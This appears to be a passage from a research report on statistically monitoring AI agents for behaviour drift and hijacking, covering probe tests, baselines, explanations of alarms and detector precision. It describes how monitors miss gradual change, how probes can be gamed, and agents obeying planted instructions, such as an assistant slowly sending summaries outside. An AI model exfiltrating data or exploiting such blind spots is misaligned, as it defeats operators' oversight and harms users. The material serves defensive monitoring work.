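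A change in the work can also hide a change in the agent. If the agent had cut its shell use in coding tasks from 80% to about 59% that April, the increase in coding tasks would have offset the cut, and its overall shell use would have stayed at 42.5%.

The overall share depends on both the work and the agent:

P(shell) = Σ P(task type) × P(shell | task type)

In *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) call a change in the inputs "virtual drift" and a change in the response to a given input "real drift". For an agent, the inputs are the tasks. A test that compares all the sessions from one month with all those from another responds to either kind of drift, so the operator needs some way to hold the tasks constant to detect a change in the agent.

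### Comparing within task types

The simplest remedy is to sort the sessions by task type, then compare the two months separately for coding and for email. The unchanged agent then has the same shares in both months, and the previously hidden fall from 80% to 59% becomes visible.

Splitting sessions by task type leaves fewer in each comparison, though, and each extra type adds another chance of a false alarm. With 100 coding sessions in March and 140 in April, a test with a Bonferroni correction for two types would detect a fall in shell use from 80% to 60% about 89% of the time. With 200 sessions a month divided equally among 20 types, the chance of detecting the same fall in one type would be only about 2%.

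A permutation test can keep all the sessions together by shuffling the month labels only within each task type. Every shuffle then has 100 coding sessions labelled March and 140 labelled April, as in the real data. For the unchanged agent, the shuffled gaps in overall shell use average 15 percentage points and mostly lie between 8 and 22, so the real gap of 15 is unremarkable. If the agent had cut its shell use to 59%, the shuffled gaps would average about 12.5 points. The real gap of zero would be far below nearly all of them, so the test would flag a change.

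The task types have to come from the requests, not from the agent's actions. If software labelled a session "coding" because the agent had used the shell, every coding session in both months would use the shell by definition. Broad task types can also make a change in the requests look like a change in the agent. If users start asking for harder programs in April, coding sessions may become longer even though the agent would have handled March's requests as before.

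### Reweighting the baseline

Another remedy is to weight the March sessions to match April's mix of tasks. Each session's weight is its task type's share in April divided by that type's share in March, which gives 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 for coding and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for email. March's weighted shell use is then 0.5 × 1.4 × 80% + 0.5 × 0.6 × 5% = 57.5%, the same as April's.

The cost is a smaller effective sample:

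n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

With these weights, March's 200 sessions have an effective sample size of about 172. If coding had grown from 5% of the work in March to 50% in April, March's ten coding sessions would have to represent half of April's work, and the effective sample size would be 38.

Weighting can't correct for a type of task that occurs in April but never occurred in March, because the baseline doesn't show how the old agent would have handled it. A type of task that occurs only in March doesn't cause this problem. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) requires only that every context in the new data was also possible in the baseline, so a week of nothing but email can still be compared with a month of varied tasks that included email.

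### When no two requests are alike

Requests are text, and an operator may not want to sort them into a few types. The context could instead be an embedding of each request, but then no two sessions would have exactly the same context, so there would be no groups of sessions to shuffle within.

Cobb and Van Looveren avoid this problem by estimating, for each context, the probability that a session with that context belongs to the new period. In the shell example, this is 140/240, or 58%, for coding and 60/160, or 37.5%, for email. Their test assigns the labels at random with these probabilities instead of shuffling them. This preserves the link between period and context. The test statistic is a version of MMD that gives weight only to pairs with similar contexts.

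They compared this with picking a subset of the baseline whose contexts match the new data. In one simulation, the data came from two groups, and a change in the groups' shares alone was not supposed to raise an alarm. The subset method raised too many false alarms, and more as the sample size grew, because larger samples made small matching errors detectable. The context-aware test kept its false-positive rate close to the intended level. It also detected a real change within one group better, because the subset method still compares members of one group with members of the other, which adds noise.

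Another experiment used photographs in six broad classes. When only one or two classes had really changed, the context-aware test detected the change more often than ordinary MMD did. With three or more, the two tests performed about equally well. None of these experiments involved agents, and the requests agents receive vary in many more ways than six classes of photographs.

Lee, Cha and Kim (2024) proved in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* that if the context is continuous, a test that keeps its false-positive rate at or below 5% for every possible pair of distributions has at most 5% power against any change. Such a test is no better at detecting changes than raising an alarm at random 5% of the time. Roughly, this is because an agent's behaviour could depend on arbitrarily fine details of a request, so different behaviour on two nearly identical requests never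 proves that the agent has changed.

Useful tests therefore need an assumption, such as that similar requests lead to similar behaviour. Sorting requests into types avoids the theorem but requires assuming that differences within a type don't matter. If they do, a change in the work can again look like a change in the agent.

### Fixed probe tasks

An operator can avoid most of these difficulties by running the same tasks on the old and new versions of an agent.

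In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed experiment of this kind with tool calls. Like Gao and colleagues, they wanted to check whether a commercial service runs the model it advertises. Each probe gives the model a simple task and several tools that would do it equally well. For example, one probe asks the model to schedule a team meeting on Thursday at 2pm and offers four calendar tools with identical descriptions but different names. Models pick up different habits for such choices in training.

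The main test has 20 probe templates and takes 50 samples of each from both the suspect service and a trusted copy of the model. It shuffles the tools every time so that a habit of picking the first one doesn't look like a preference for a particular tool. Answering without a tool and making a malformed call also count as choices.

The test compares the choices using MMD with a same-tool kernel that counts only pairs from the same template. Its statistic, T, is therefore again the sum of the squared differences in the shares, where each share is a fraction of all 1,000 samples from a service. If, for a given template, one tool drops from 40 choices to 10 and another rises from 10 to 40, that template adds 2 × 0.03² = 0.0018 to T. The permutation test shuffles the labels only within templates, as with task types. Because T is a sum over templates, the tester can see which ones contributed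 most.

The researchers tested 36 openly available models with up to 14 billion parameters. The test found a difference in all 630 pairs of different models and in none of the 36 comparisons of a model with itself. Finding no false positives in 36 comparisons is compatible with an actual false-positive rate of up to about 8%. Two tests on text, the MMD test by Gao and colleagues and the rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues, also found a difference in all 630 pairs, but the rank-based test gave two false positives.

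The tests differed much more when Wang and colleagues kept the model the same and added a system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider or operator puts before the user's request. On each of five small models, they tried a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant" and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. In a separate experiment with six models, they added either a safety policy or an agent framework's instructions.

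| Added system prompt | AgentProv | MMD on text | Rank-based test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single space | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| One sentence | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Customer-service prompt | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Safety policy | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Agent framework | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The first three rows give the paper's headline false-positive rates of 7% for AgentProv, 67% for MMD on text and 53% for the rank-based test. The 7% is one alarm in 15, so the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 32%. Over all five rows, the rates are 11%, 67% and 74%. AgentProv's advantage is still large, but its two alarms under the agent framework matter most to operators, because their agents always run inside a framework. A third text-based test, which compares embeddings of the responses, raised only three alarms in the first 15 cases, which suggests that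 some of the other text tests' false alarms come from comparing exact tokens.

These alarms are false only if the test is meant to detect a change of model. The added prompts may well have changed the distribution of texts, which is what the text tests measure. A customer checking a provider wants a test that ignores system prompts, but an operator may want one that detects changes to them. Chauvin and colleagues recount that on three occasions in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of these changes and a bad update for the third. A test that ignores system prompts could easily miss such a change.

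It is also unclear what AgentProv detects. When Wang and colleagues replaced all the tool names with random strings, the test still separated all 66 pairs of the 12 models. With random names, identical descriptions and a random order, a model has little basis for choosing one tool over another, so some of the signal may come from how often each model makes no call or a malformed one. The one false alarm under the customer-service prompt fits this explanation, because it came from a model whose tool-call format had changed.

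AgentProv is less sensitive to partial or mild changes. When a service replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4o mini for some requests, the test detected the change at 60% of requests but not at 50%. When GPT-5.4 mini replaced GPT-5.4, the share had to reach 70%. AgentProv and both text tests accepted two models compressed to 8 bits. At 4 bits, AgentProv rejected one of the two models, while the text tests rejected both.

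The researchers also audited nine services whose true configuration they didn't know. AgentProv accepted seven, MMD on text accepted one, and the rank-based test accepted two. Five services counted more input tokens than the researchers had sent, which suggests a hidden system prompt, and AgentProv accepted four of those five. Those four results are consistent with honest providers adding harmless prompts, but nobody can confirm this from outside.

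A full audit takes 1,000 requests per service and costs less than a dollar. With half as many templates, ten instead of 20, the audit still separated 99.8% of the pairs. With all 20 templates but only five samples each, it separated 66%, and tripling the number of templates raised that only to 69%.

Probing a working agent would cost more, because each sample is a whole session. AgentProv tests a single tool choice, so it can't detect that an agent has started to send summaries before checking them. The tester also needs a trusted copy of the model, or recorded results from the old version of the agent. A provider that recognises the probes could answer them with the genuine model. When the researchers trained a cheaper model to imitate a larger one on 48 templates, it passed on those templates but failed on 12 others, so it helps to keep some probes secret and replace them regularly. An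 agent may also behave differently under probes than it does at work.

Fixed items can also show whether the rater has changed. If a language model rates the assistant's emails for pushiness and the ratings rise, either the emails or the rater may have changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of human-rated items and having the model rate them again from time to time. A change in the assistant doesn't affect these items, so if the model's ratings of them shift, the rater has changed.

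### Allowing for harmless variation

Even with fixed probes, a model's answers are sensitive to trivial details of the prompt. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama-3 8B a yes-or-no question about whether the statistician RA Fisher was great. It answered yes 87.0% of the time when the name was written "RA Fisher" and 94.8% when it was "R.A. Fisher". They collected 168,700 answers to each version, but about 210 of each would be enough for an ordinary test to detect such a gap 80% of the time. The wording of the final question varies slightly within the paper, so the periods in the name may not account for the whole gap.

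An operator who adds a date to every probe or fixes a typo could set off an alarm in the same way. Acharyya and colleagues address this by changing the null hypothesis. Their test requires the new question's distribution of answers to match that of at least one of a set of harmless rewordings, rather than that of one old question. This is a composite null hypothesis, meaning that it covers several distributions.

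The test samples m rewordings, estimates the share of yes answers p̂ for each, and calculates the distance from the new question's share, p̂′, to the nearest one:

T = min |p̂ⱼ − p̂′|

The test raises an alarm if T exceeds a threshold, which depends on the number of rewordings, the number of answers to each and how widely the shares vary between rewordings. In Richter and colleagues' betting test, the operator has to pick the tolerance ε, but here the rewordings show how much harmless variation to expect.

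For the Fisher question, the rewordings added titles such as "Professor", wrote the name in other ways or replaced "was a" with "worked as a". The test then flagged "R.A. Fisher" far less often. It still had high power to detect a change from "statistician" to "eugenicist", and with enough answers it could also detect a change to "geneticist".

The method needs a lot of data. In one run with a budget of five million answers, it used 26 rewordings with about 192,000 answers each. The whole experiment covered only one yes-or-no question and took roughly 20 million prompts, 100 hours on a graphics chip and $200. The guarantee on false alarms assumes that the shares for harmless rewordings are spread evenly over their range, but the paper's data suggest that they aren't.

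Tolerance also reduces the test's power. In the same run, the estimated range for harmless rewordings was 0.898 to 1 and the threshold was 0.085, so a new question's share could fall to about 0.81 without an alarm, whatever the reason. The range widens further if the operator includes rewordings that change the meaning.

A less demanding version of the idea would use the agent's own history. The operator could calculate MMD² between many pairs of past weeks in which nobody changed the agent, then raise an alarm only when the MMD² between a new week and the baseline exceeds nearly all of those values. The threshold would then account for ordinary week-to-week variation in the work, but the test could miss a small change in the agent.

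### When should the baseline change?

An operator can compare each new week with a frozen baseline from a fixed period, or with a rolling baseline such as the week before. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) uses both on online shopping data and notes that the frozen baseline needs much less computing. A third option is to keep adding new sessions to the old ones, which *No Free Lunch But A Cheaper Supper* (2019) calls a landmark window.

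The choice matters most for slow change. Suppose an assistant sends 10% of its summaries to outside addresses in its first week, and the share then rises by one percentage point a week. The assistant has 200 sessions a week, and 12 weeks later the operator runs a test at the 5% significance level.

| Baseline | Share in baseline | Share now | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous week | 21% | 22% | 6% |
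| All 12 earlier weeks | 15.5% | 22% | 58% |
| First week, frozen | 10% | 22% | 91% |

A test that compares each week with the previous one is barely more likely to raise an alarm for this change than for no change at all. Each small step becomes part of the rolling baseline before the next one comes, and this can continue until the assistant sends everything outside.

A frozen baseline becomes outdated after a legitimate change, such as a new group of users. Every later week then differs from it, so the alarm goes off every week and doesn't help the operator detect new problems. Keeping old baselines is useful because work can also return to an earlier pattern, as with end-of-quarter reports.

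A reasonable compromise is to run both comparisons, since the rolling one still catches sudden changes, and to replace the frozen baseline only after someone has examined the difference. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) recommends that hospitals switch to a newer, validated reference once a drift has settled and people have audited it. In one example with chest X-rays, the researchers reset the monitor on 1 January 2021 using data from the previous three months. Replacing the baseline automatically after each alarm would be much riskier, because the behaviour that caused the alarm would become the new baseline.

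Planned updates are easier to handle because the operator knows the date. Before switching the model, the operator can run the probes on both versions, decide whether the differences are acceptable, and record new sessions as the next baseline. Labelling each baseline with the versions of the model, system prompt, tools and encoder lets the operator rule out invalid comparisons between different setups.

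Tools can also change without the operator's involvement. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) collected 107 real cases from sources such as software registries and changelogs. It covers changes such as moved web addresses, new data formats and withdrawn functions. If a mail service starts requiring a draft before each message, the assistant's transitions will change even though neither the assistant nor its work has changed. To check for this, an operator can run the probes twice, once with the live tools and once with simulated tools that return recorded results. If the agent behaves differently only with the live tools, the cause is probably in the tools.

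## What does an alarm tell the person who reads it?

An operator can't tell from a p-value which sessions to open or what to look for in them. How much more the operator can learn from an alarm depends on what the test compared.

### From a single step to a distance

The table ranks the methods from the most specific alarm to the least.

| Method | What the operator learns | What remains unknown |
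|---|---|---|
| Surprisal or a new-transition rule | In one session, *send* came straight after *read* | Whether the assistant had a reason |
| Chi-squared or MMD on tool shares | *Read* fell from 70% of calls to 50% | Which sessions changed, and how |
| KS on a named feature | Emails became longer | What the extra text contains |
| Outlier score on embeddings | One session is far from the baseline | In what respect it differs |
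| MMD on embeddings | April's texts differ from March's | Which texts differ, and in what respect |

An operator can check the first alarm by reading one step of one session, but the last alarm gives them only two sets of texts, with no indication of what to look for. A KS alarm falls between these because the position of the widest gap shows where the distributions differ. In the session-length example, the gap was widest at five calls, so the operator knows that April had more sessions of six or more calls.

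### Splitting the statistic

When MMD compares tool choices, the operator can split the statistic into one part per tool. In the earlier example, MMD² was 0.06, the sum of the squared differences in the tools' shares. The last column shows the parts of a chi-squared statistic for the same shares, assuming 100 independent calls a month.

| Tool | March | April | Part of MMD² | Part of chi-squared |
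|---|---|---|---|---|
| *read* | 70% | 50% | 0.04 | 3.3 |
| *write* | 20% | 30% | 0.01 | 2.0 |
| *send* | 10% | 20% | 0.01 | 3.3 |

*Read* accounts for two-thirds of MMD², but *send* contributes as much as *read* to chi-squared. Chi-squared divides each squared difference by the expected number of calls, so it gives more weight to rare tools. An operator who worries about rare, risky tools should therefore also look at each tool's contribution to chi-squared.

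Even the largest part may not show which behaviour changed, because shares must add up to 100%. Suppose the assistant made 700 reads, 200 writes and 100 sends in March, then 700 reads, 420 writes and 280 sends in April. These counts give exactly the shares in the table, yet the assistant reads as much as before. Checking the number of calls per session avoids mistaking a smaller share of reads for fewer reads.

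A change in order can be split the same way. When *read, check, send* became *read, send, check*, a kernel that counts shared transitions gave an MMD² of 4. The two transitions that disappeared and the two that appeared each contribute 1. AgentProv's statistic can likewise be split by probe template.

Embeddings have no ready-made categories, but an operator can create some by choosing reference points. *Two-sample Statistics Based on Anisotropic Kernels* (2017) describes an MMD statistic that measures how close each sample lies, on average, to each reference point, then averages the squared differences between the two samples over all the points. If the reference points are familiar texts, such as a typical sales summary and a typical apology, the operator can see which text contributes most to the statistic.

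### The witness function

With any kernel, the operator can also score individual texts, using the witness function, whose averages differ most between the two months. For each function f in the class that the kernel defines, the kernel lets us write the difference in averages as an inner product, which measures how well two functions line up:

E[f(x)] − E[f(y)] = ⟨f, μ_March − μ_April⟩

Here x is a March text, y is an April text, and μ_March(z) is the average similarity of a text z to March's texts. All the functions in the class have a length of at most 1. As with arrows, the inner product is largest when f points in the same direction as μ_March − μ_April. Apart from a scaling factor, the witness function is therefore:

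w(z) = E[k(x, z)] − E[k(y, z)]

A text's w is its average similarity to March's texts minus its average similarity to April's. The average of w over March's texts minus its average over April's equals MMD². For the tool calls in the table, w is 0.2 for *read* and −0.1 for each of the others. Its average is 0.11 in March and 0.05 in April, so MMD² is 0.06.

To investigate an alarm on emails, the operator scores every email with w and reads the ten highest and the ten lowest. The highest-scoring emails are most typical of what was more common in March, and the lowest-scoring are most typical of what was more common in April. The operator still has to work out what the emails in each group have in common.

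The operator has to leave out each email's similarity to itself, as in the unbiased estimate of MMD². In the earlier example with 384 coordinates, one of which had shifted, MMD² was about 0.001. With 200 texts a month and the median bandwidth, including self-similarity would add about 0.006 to the gap, so the ranking would mostly reflect which month each email came from.

A strongly negative score means that emails of that kind were more common in April than in March, not that the email is odd. Suppose March's emails were half summaries and half payment reminders, while April's were 30% summaries, 69% reminders and 1% gibberish. With a kernel that is 1 for emails of the same kind and 0 otherwise, w is 0.20 for summaries, −0.19 for reminders and −0.01 for gibberish. The gibberish would have the highest outlier score, but it contributes almost nothing to the difference between the months.

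Dorigo (2026), in *Localizing Global Discrepancies*, makes this distinction for particle physics, where a new particle may show up as too many events of an ordinary kind. He also estimated each event's contribution to MMD from random batches of data. With five million batches of 1,000 events, the estimates correlated with the witness function w at 0.9993. An operator can therefore calculate w directly instead of using batches.

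### Learned test locations

The witness function ignores noise, so it may be large at a point where the similarities vary a lot from text to text. Jitkrittum, Szabó and colleagues (2016), in *Interpretable Distribution Features with Maximum Testing Power*, instead look for the points that make a test most powerful, which they call test locations. With one location v, the test pairs each March text with an April text and calculates:

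zᵢ = k(xᵢ, v) − k(yᵢ, v)

λ = n z̄² / s²

Here n is the number of pairs, and z̄ and s² are the mean and variance of the differences zᵢ. z̄ estimates the witness function at v from the sample. If nothing has changed, λ exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. Software uses half of the data to find the location and bandwidth with the largest λ, then runs the test on the other half.

Jitkrittum and colleagues tried this on papers from a machine-learning conference, representing each paper by how often it used each of 2,000 words. With a cut-off of 0.01, the test distinguished papers on deep learning from papers on Bayesian inference in 95% of trials, compared with 91% for MMD and 3% when the location was chosen at random. When both sets contained Bayesian papers, the test raised a false alarm in 1.2% of trials.

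They then listed the words with the largest values in the learned locations. When they compared papers on Bayesian inference with papers on neuroscience, the top seven words included "spike", "markov" and "cortex", which make sense, and "iii", which doesn't. The three sensible words were among the title keywords the researchers had used to sort the papers, so finding them again was a fairly easy test.

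When each coordinate stands for a word, an operator can read the flagged words directly. A location in embedding space is a list of several hundred numbers, so the operator would have to read the texts closest to it to interpret it.

### Can a classifier tell the months apart?

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes a test that trains a classifier to guess which of two samples an item came from. To compare March with April, the operator mixes 200 sessions from each month, trains the classifier on half of them, and counts its correct guesses on the rest. If nothing has changed, each guess has a 50% chance of being right. An alarm at the 5% level then requires at least 113 correct guesses out of 200, or 56.5%.

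A classifier's accuracy is easy to interpret. One that is right 57% of the time has found a difference but still misclassifies 43% of the sessions. The operator can also read the sessions it classified most confidently, or check which features it relied on. On the conference papers that Jitkrittum and colleagues used, a small neural network detected the difference in every trial of all five comparisons between subject areas.

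The test wastes information. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out that it can't use the full sample to calculate the statistic, and that counting right and wrong guesses reduces its power. *Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks* (2019) addresses the second problem by averaging the classifier's logit, a score that also reflects its confidence. The logit acts as a witness function, so the operator can rank texts by it. *A Witness Two-Sample Test* (Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2021) uses kernels to learn a witness function on one part of the data, then compares the function's averages for the two samples on the other part. Its power is comparable to or better than MMD's.

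A classifier may also find a difference that doesn't matter. Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared real photographs of bedrooms and faces with computer-generated ones. The classifiers were almost always right, however good the generated images looked, because those images contained a faint checkerboard pattern. The researchers got more useful comparisons after converting the images into features from a network trained on natural photographs.

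### Descriptions in words

A language model can read samples from both months and suggest what distinguishes them. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) built such a system in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*. A proposer, GPT-3, receives five texts from each set and completes a sentence about how they differ, repeating this to produce 60 suggestions. A second model, the verifier, then checks each suggestion on 400 random pairs of texts, and the system keeps the five that best separate the sets.

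They tested it on 54 pairs of text collections for which people had already described the difference. The table counts the best of the five descriptions for each pair.

| System | Mostly the same meaning as a human description | Same or close |
|---|---|---|
| Large GPT-3, extra training, verifier | 31 | 41 (76%) |
| Smaller GPT-3, extra training, verifier | 22 | 33 (61%) |
| Smaller GPT-3, verifier | 11 | 17 (31%) |
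| Smaller GPT-3 alone | 4 | 4 (7%) |

Adding the verifier raised the smaller model from 4 pairs to 17, so checking suggestions on more data helps a lot. Current language models would probably do better than GPT-3. But even with the best system, an operator would have received five descriptions without knowing which was right, and in about a quarter of cases none was close.

In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the user also gives the system a goal, which states what they want to know. The researchers created 300 pairs of text sets that differed in two ways, such as topic and language, with a goal that concerned only one of them. Including the goal made the system correct 12% more often. The researchers measure a description's validity as the share of texts it fits in one set minus the share it fits in the other.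 If "mentions a deadline" fits 40% of April's emails and 25% of March's, its validity is 0.15.

*VERBA* (2025) describes another way to judge a description of how two models differ. An evaluator receives the description, an input and the first model's output, and predicts the second model's output. The evaluation separately scores cases where the models disagree, since an evaluator could do well on the others by copying the first model's output.

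The most thorough test of descriptions of changed models is in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026). Their system groups prompts by subject, shows a language model about 20 pairs of responses from each group, and asks for one description of how the two models' responses differ. Another language model uses the description to score new responses without knowing which model wrote them. A description passes if the scores separate the two models better than chance, with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limiting the false discovery rate to 5%.

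To test whether the system finds a known change, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite a hidden instruction to adopt one of 36 personas. They did four runs per persona, each producing descriptions from 35 groups of prompts about other personas. In every run, at least one description matched the hidden persona. Across all groups, 65% of the descriptions matched, according to a language-model judge that agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

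The system then examined three real changes to models. In one, the researchers had edited ten facts in Llama 3 8B, including one about the capital of Albania. Tests that compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" showed almost no effect. According to the descriptions, however, the edited model drifted into politics involving Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, even when asked about entertainers.

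Another model was a version of Llama 2 7B trained to forget Harry Potter. With prompts about personality and values, none of the 135 descriptions passed. With prompts that ask the model to complete sentences about people and other subjects, about 10 of 50 passed, with an average AUROC of only 0.59. The changed model gave vaguer and less accurate answers, which an operator using only the first set of prompts would not have found.

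### Comparing sparse-autoencoder features

Another way to get readable differences is to use a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that converts a language model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any given text. Researchers label each feature by reading the texts that activate it, often with a language model's help. An operator can run both months' texts through the same language model and autoencoder and compare how often each feature is active.

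This turns an embedding back into thousands of rates, many of which can differ by chance. With 10,000 features and no real change, about 500 would differ significantly at the 5% level. Suppose a feature labelled "urgency" is active in 2% of March's emails and 10% of April's, with 200 emails a month. The p-value is about 0.0008, far above the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.000005 for 10,000 features, so the difference is not significant. If the operator had used other data to pick ten features to test, the cut-off would be 0.005 and the same difference would be significant. The label could still be wrong, so the operator should read some of the emails that activate the feature.

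### Is the explanation true, and is it the cause?

Sorting emails by w always produces a top ten, even if the alarm was false, and a person or a language model will usually find something those ten share. A description therefore needs to be tested on emails that were not used to write it.

Setting some of April's sessions aside before running the first test is safer than splitting the data after an alarm. If the full data set differed by chance, each half is likely to contain some of the same accidental difference, and a false description could pass on both. The operator could also use new sessions from May, but a description that was true of April may then fail because the change has ended.

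Testing many descriptions also calls for a stricter significance cut-off. Zhong and colleagues use 0.001 in their 2023 system, but they apply it to the same half of the data they used to generate the descriptions. They reserve the other half for an independent evaluation.

A description can pass every such test without identifying the cause. In the persona experiment by Pope and colleagues, nearly all the descriptions passed, but about a third did not match the persona that caused the difference. Most of the mismatched descriptions captured related but vaguer traits. The system also tends to combine several differences in one description because this helps tell the models apart, and not every part has to be accurate.

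A true description such as "April's emails mention invoices more often" may reflect a change in the agent's tasks rather than in the agent. If the difference also appears on fixed probe tasks, the operator can rerun those tasks with the new model and the old system prompt. If the difference disappears, it depended on the new prompt.

It is less clear whether explanations help people make better decisions. None of the experiments above measured how often analysts correctly judged a mixture of true and false alarms with and without explanations. This would be worth measuring because a fluent but wrong explanation could make an analyst more confident in a false alarm.

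*Beyond One Output* (2026) shows that people find it hard to compare sets of language-model outputs without help. Participants had no shared idea of what makes two texts similar. One wondered whether stories with different plots were similar if they were all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. The number of outputs participants needed to form an impression ranged from a handful to hundreds.

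### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection combines a statistical filter with written explanations. Google announced it at its Cloud Next conference in April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*. In September 2026 it was still in private preview, for agents that run on Google's platform.

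Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers. Statistical and small machine-learning models scan all the traffic and select unusual sessions. A language model then classifies each selected session as a threat or not and explains why. A third layer can examine individual tool calls and their arguments.

Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes a session in which a user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time. The agent calls its listing tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call fails, and the agent breaks no explicit rule. The first layer flags the session because its calls are numerous and repetitive. The language model classifies the session as systematic scraping, and the system reports "Resource exhaustion" with critical severity and a probability of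 95%. It also recommends measures such as limiting or blocking the user's access to the tool.

The explanation is much more useful than an outlier score because the operator can check the repeated calls against the trace. But the word "scraping" implies a motive. An employee doing an annual stock check could produce the same calls, so the operator would need to know who the user was and what they were allowed to see to tell the two apart.

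Google Cloud defines the confidence score as the likelihood that a session contains a true anomaly. If the score is accurate, about 95 of every 100 findings scored at 95% should be correct. An operator could check this by investigating 100 such findings. With an accurate score, there is only about a 3% chance that ten or more would be wrong.

Neither Google's overview nor the Help Net Security report gives a detection rate, a false-positive rate or any evidence that the scores are accurate. The inventory case shows how the system is supposed to work, but it is easy for a statistical filter to catch because the number of calls is so unusual. The language model examines only the sessions that the first layer selects. If that layer selected 60% of hijacked sessions and the language model identified 90% of those, the system would find 54% of all hijacked sessions, however good its explanations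 were.

### Name the features first or explain the alarm later?

Naming features in advance makes an alarm easier to understand. *What is Different Between These Datasets?* (2024) compares human and machine-written texts on attributes such as formal language, neutral tone and technical references. A difference in one of these needs little explanation, and the operator can use all the data to test it. But the test may miss a change in anything else.

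A broad test followed by an explanation can find changes that nobody listed in advance, but finding and checking the explanation takes extra data. A test with 80% power on the full data has only about 51% on half of it. Pope and colleagues report that each description costs about nine cents, which is low for an occasional audit, though they consider their method unsuitable for real-time monitoring.

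An operator can run both kinds of test and use the named features to interpret the result of the broad test. Suppose KS shows that April's emails are longer, and MMD on their embeddings also raises an alarm. The operator can repeat the MMD test but shuffle the month labels only among emails of similar length, as with task types. If the alarm persists, length doesn't explain the whole difference, and the operator has reason to look for another description.

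A description that passes the test on fresh data can then be added to the list of named features, which makes the same change easier to recognise next time. Adding features reduces power only slightly, since going from 10 to 20 with a Bonferroni correction widens the critical KS gap by about 6%.

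## How well do these methods find hijacked or misbehaving agents?

Hijacked sessions are probably rare, and even a fairly accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Published evaluations tend not to show this. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven studies of detectors that read agent traces. In the test sets that mixed harmless and bad cases, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the cases, and no study varied that share. They therefore tested several detectors with rarer attacks, with tools missing from training, and with sessions from a second benchmark.

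### Two benchmarks and five detectors

The first benchmark, AgentDrift, has 12,536 synthetic sessions covering email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. In 5,536 of them, the agent obeys a planted instruction fully, partly or after a delay. Another 4,000 sessions are ordinary, 1,500 are harmless but hard to tell from attacks, and in the remaining 1,500 the attack fails.

The second benchmark, AgentDojo, provides recorded runs of five commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. The main comparison used 2,294 hijacked sessions and 392 harmless ones.

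Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on labelled sessions, including attacks. The simplest uses only the ten general measurements, such as session length. The combined detector adds tool counts, and the sequence model adds the tool names in order. The embedding detector uses an embedding of each step, and the text detector uses word frequencies.

Each detector's threshold was the score that 80% of the hijacked training sessions reached. The researchers did not adjust the thresholds on the test data, just as an operator could not adjust them on attacks that haven't happened yet.

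### Precision at a 2% attack rate

The combined detector had an AUROC of 0.879. It flagged 77.1% of the hijacked sessions and 19.2% of the harmless ones. Precision, unlike AUROC, depends on the share of sessions that are hijacked. At these rates, if 20 of 1,000 sessions were hijacked, the detector would flag about 15 of them and about 188 of the 980 harmless ones. Its precision would be 0.076, or about 12 false alarms for every correct one.

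The same calculation for any attack rate is:

precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of sessions that are hijacked, T is the share of hijacked sessions that the detector flags, and F is its false-positive rate. The formula assumes that T and F stay the same as attacks become rarer.

| Detector | AUROC | Hijacked sessions flagged | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
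| Ten general measurements | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 0.054 |
| Combined | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 0.076 |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 0.238 |
| Text | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 1.000 |

The text detector flagged none of the 825 harmless sessions, but its true precision could still be as low as 0.771. Its near-perfect score, like the embedding detector's, mostly reflects AgentDrift's templates.

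The sequence model is a better guide to what an operator might achieve. Suppose the office assistant runs 2,000 sessions a day and 40 of them are hijacked. The sequence model would find about 27 of these and raise about 88 false alarms. At an hour per alarm, checking all 115 or so would take about 14 people a full working day.

The next table applies the formula to other attack rates.

| Share of hijacked sessions | Precision, combined detector | Precision, sequence model |
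|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| 2% | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 0.1% | 0.004 | 0.015 |

A test set with equal numbers of hijacked and harmless sessions would therefore make both detectors look good. Nobody knows the true attack rate for most agents. Abbasi and colleagues mainly studied rates from 1% to 10%. They chose the lower limit because of the size of their test set, so even 1% may well be too high for many organisations.

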